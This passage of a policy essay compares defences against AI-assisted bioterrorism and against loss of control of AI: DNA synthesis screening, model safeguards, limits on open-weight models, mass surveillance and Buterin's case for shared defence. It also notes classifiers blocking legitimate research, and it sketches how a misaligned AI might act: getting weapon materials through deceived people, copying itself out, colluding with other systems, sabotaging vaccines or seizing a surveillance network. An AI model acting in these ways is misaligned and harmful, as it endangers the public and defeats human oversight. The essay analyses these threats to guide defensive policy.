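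According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said after September 11 that if there was a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. Cheney's rule in effect counts all of the possible deaths, while an estimate of expected deaths would count only 1% of them. The rule also ignores the harm that the response itself might do, and in Iraq that harm turned out to be much greater than the danger.

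Both precedents show that people who fear an attacker enough can stop asking whether a policy would hinder him, though neither shows that terrorists with advanced weapons are imaginary. The table compares the main measures that governments and companies now use or are considering.

| Measure | Whom it hinders most | Who can avoid it | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Small groups that have to buy materials | States with their own laboratories | Closes one route to a weapon, at least for a while |
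| Safeguards in closed models | Novices | Users of open-weight models | Little, apart from better security and monitoring |
| Limits on open-weight models | People whom closed models refuse | Anyone with a copy from before the limits | Mixed |
| Surveillance of possible attackers | Plotters who need helpers or suppliers | Careful loners, unless surveillance is extreme | Little, and it could give a hostile system a powerful tool |
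| Clean air and early detection of disease | Anyone who spreads a disease through the air | Attackers who use other weapons | Weakens one kind of attack, whoever carries it out |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

To screen an order, a supplier compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when the synthesis of a poliovirus alarmed the industry. Screening has mostly been voluntary, so responsible suppliers have had to compete with others that save money by skipping it.

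The heads of the leading AI companies asked Congress to end this in an open letter of June 2026, which FAI helped to organise. Besides screening, they asked for suppliers to keep records of what they sell. Investigators could then trace an attack to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious, and the risk of being traced might deter some attackers. One of the organisers called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

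Congress has still not passed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January and which went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would direct the commerce secretary to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, and would set up a place to test new biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House got its own bill on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as in committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

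The White House has moved faster, though it missed its own deadline by 15 months. On 5 November 2026 it issued a national screening policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software tested by a federal standards agency, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that approved software has not authorised. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

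But the policy covers only recipients of federal grants, so it does not directly restrict terrorists. It leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals without such grants, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also weaken or cancel it. The policy is therefore useful mainly because it creates standards and tested software that a law could later extend to everyone.

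Foreign suppliers are another gap. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty if companies abroad had to follow them to sell to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

Technology may open further gaps. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcome the White House policy but warn that, because of new laboratory methods and AI agents, today's screening is no longer enough by itself. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity, and want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They would give screening a lower priority if technology overtook it.

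Screening passes Leahy's test better than the Clipper chip did, because a small group can't easily make its own DNA from scratch. Screening also affects far fewer people. Hellman signed a letter against the Clipper chip in 1994 and the letter in favour of screening in 2026.

Screening would also give some protection against a misaligned AI system. A system without a laboratory would need to order materials for a biological weapon, either directly or through people it had paid or deceived, and the supplier could check the order without knowing who was behind it. This protection would last only as long as the system depended on human suppliers. Consensus-1, the AI that kills nearly everyone in *AI 2027*, has its own factories. Screening also does nothing to stop a system that seeks power through hacking, persuasion or money.

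### Safeguards in models

Refusals and classifiers hinder novices most, because novices have the most to gain from help and may not know how to make their requests look harmless. Attackers can still switch to an open-weight model, so safeguards on closed models do less well on Leahy's test than screening does.

A model's refusals are weak evidence about its own aims, as the story of Agent-5 illustrates. A classifier is slightly more useful because it is separate from the model and can block dangerous instructions regardless of why the model produced them. But a company may apply its classifiers only to the public version, and in *AI 2027* the dangerous system is one the company uses internally.

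Two less visible precautions address both dangers better. Strong security around a model's parameters makes it harder for terrorists or spies to steal them and for the model to copy itself to outside computers. Companies that monitor customers for suspicious activity can monitor their own AI agents in much the same way. Someone who cares about both dangers might therefore value a well-guarded data centre more than having the model refuse more requests.

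### Limits on open-weight models

People who want limits on open-weight models say that publishing a very capable one would give every terrorist a permanent copy. Supporters of open models answer that outside researchers can study them closely, that users can keep their data private, and that without them people would depend on a few large companies.

The US government has so far sided mostly with the supporters of open models. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting such models and recommended monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to publish open models.

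American limits on encryption exports are an obvious comparison. By the late 1990s foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the limits did little except hurt American companies, as Kehl and colleagues recount. Similarly, DeepSeek published R1 from China, beyond the reach of any American ban. But a government that wanted an international agreement on AI would have far fewer developers to persuade, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power, whereas one skilled programmer could write good encryption software.

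Limits would also miss terrorists who use closed models. Former members of Boko Haram say the group used several and changed accounts when a company blocked one. A general ban is therefore hard to justify. The case is stronger for delaying the release of a particular model if tests show that it substantially helps novices make a biological weapon, since a delay of a year or two could give suppliers and health services time to prepare.

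Limits on publishing models could both reduce and increase the risk of losing control. Nobody could shut down every copy of a misaligned open model, and somebody like the creator of ChaosGPT would probably set one loose for fun. But a model's hidden aims are easier to find if thousands of researchers can examine it than if only its maker can. The limits also wouldn't protect against a dangerous system that a company never intended to publish.

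### Watching possible attackers

Police already watch people they suspect of terrorism. Monrad and colleagues want to extend this by collecting warning signs from other parts of the biotechnology industry, such as laboratories that do experiments for hire, and passing evidence of misuse to the police. A novice who asks a chatbot about a virus and then tries to hire a laboratory might look harmless to each company but worrying to anyone who saw both requests.

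In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom imagines a much more extreme system in which everyone on Earth wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings continuously and alerts a human officer if the wearer seems to be building a forbidden weapon. The officer can look more closely, call the wearer or send help to the scene. Anyone who takes the tag off gets a visit. Bostrom calculated that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of global economic output.

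He argues that if a technology ever let almost anyone destroy a city, ordinary policing would fail and only a system like this might work, but he doesn't recommend building it today. He recognises that it could help a tyrant, and suggests that several independent bodies should have to agree before anyone could use the recordings. This safeguard resembles the Clipper chip's split keys, which failed to win the public's trust.

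The system would also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack, and the software catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 990 plotters and about 800,000 innocent people, so officers would investigate roughly 800 innocent people for every plotter. These numbers are invented, but any search for a tiny group in a large population has this problem.

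Surveillance on this scale might be worse than useless against loss of control. It monitors people rather than AI systems, although it might expose people who were helping one. Because no human staff could watch eight billion recordings, AI would have to run it. A misaligned system that took over the network would be able to locate everyone and identify those organising against it.

### Few hands or many?

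These measures can reduce one danger while increasing another, because terrorists and AI systems are dangerous for different reasons. If only three companies have the most powerful AI, a terrorist can get it only from them, and each can refuse him. But those companies, or a government that controls them, gain power over everyone else. Their AI may also have aims they didn't intend, and nobody else would have a system strong enough to resist it.

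If everyone has powerful AI, no company or government can easily dominate the rest, and a single misaligned system would face many others. But terrorists would have it too, and many more systems could be misaligned.

Keeping AI in few hands could still help with misalignment indirectly. Three companies can agree to slow down more easily than 300 can, and could spend the extra time on safety, but they could just as easily race one another.

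### Buterin's case for shared defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that people who want to keep AI in few hands have given up on defence too early. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, so he argues that people should also be able to protect themselves against a plague in 2030.

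His main example is airborne disease. He suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by another 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

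That is roughly right at the top of his range. Without immunity or precautions, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak dies out when the number falls below one, so a tenfold cut would not be enough. The result also depends on how many buildings have clean air. If half of all infections happened in places without it, the overall cut would be about sevenfold. That would not stop measles, but it would easily stop a disease like the original strain of COVID-19, in which each case led to about three others. Buterin's individual figures are guesses, so the calculation shows only that such defences could be powerful.

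He makes a similar argument about hacking. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do great damage, but if software developers had one too, they could find the bugs before release. He also wants people to have their own AI to point out when something is manipulating them, even if it is slightly weaker than an AI that is brilliant at persuasion. He doesn't expect these defenses to guarantee victory, but a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

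For these reasons Buterin wants defences that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He distrusts universal surveillance because a powerful AI could turn it against people. He also thinks hostility to open models becomes more dangerous if safety depends on nobody getting far ahead. He would still like to slow the development of superintelligent AI, perhaps through a treaty on advanced computer chips, and he says that open publication does not justify speeding it up.

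Buterin's case is weakest on who would build the defences. In *AI 2027*, the best AI systems are secretly working together, and people depend on them for new technology. Such systems could delay work on an air filter or design a faulty vaccine. Buterin accepts that his defences would need local control and protection from hacking, but in the scenario the world has already lost both. His approach works only if many independent AI systems exist before one pulls ahead.

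Terrorists pose a different problem because they can act quickly. A group can download an open model on the day of its release, while fitting clean-air equipment in millions of schools and offices would take years. That is a reason to start installing it now, before more capable open models arrive. The equipment would be useful in an ordinary flu season, and it would work equally well against a disease released by a cult, a government or an AI system. Few other measures help against both terrorism and loss of control of AI without giving anyone more power.

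### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about terrorists for their own benefit. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He was responding to a report about state-sponsored hackers, but critics make the same charge about warnings of biological weapons. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had published some of the best-known open models.

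Anthropic and OpenAI do have a commercial motive to emphasize terrorism. They sell access to closed models, so rules against open ones would remove cheap competition. Warning that a model could help make a weapon also implies that the model is very capable. And terrorism is easier for a company to discuss than loss of control, because the blame falls on a customer rather than on the product.

The companies' behaviour fits this account only partly. Their classifiers have blocked a lot of legitimate research, which annoys paying customers. OpenAI published a trial in 2024 in which GPT-4 gave no statistically significant help. Amodei also names AI companies among the organisations that might use AI to seize power, which a company that wanted only to flatter itself would be unlikely to say.

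The June 2026 letter is poor evidence for the charge, because its signers did not ask for limits on open models. They included Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and the head of policy at EleutherAI, a research group known for publishing open models. AI companies had little to lose by supporting the letter, since the proposed rules would apply to DNA makers. But some leaders of that industry signed too, including the heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. They have their own reason to want a law, which would force less careful rivals to pay for screening too. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the risks of screening policy.

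Many other signatories have less to gain. They include the microbiologist David Relman, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, and Drew Endy, who is less worried about chatbots. Even Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical about AI risks and thinks attackers should be stopped where they get their materials, signed.

So many people with conflicting interests and opinions probably wouldn't support screening if it were merely a scheme to help AI companies. But people could sign the letter whatever they thought of AI, so the signatures can't show that the companies describe their own models fairly. A laboratory trial of a 2026 model, paid for and run by people with no stake in the result, would be a much better test of that.
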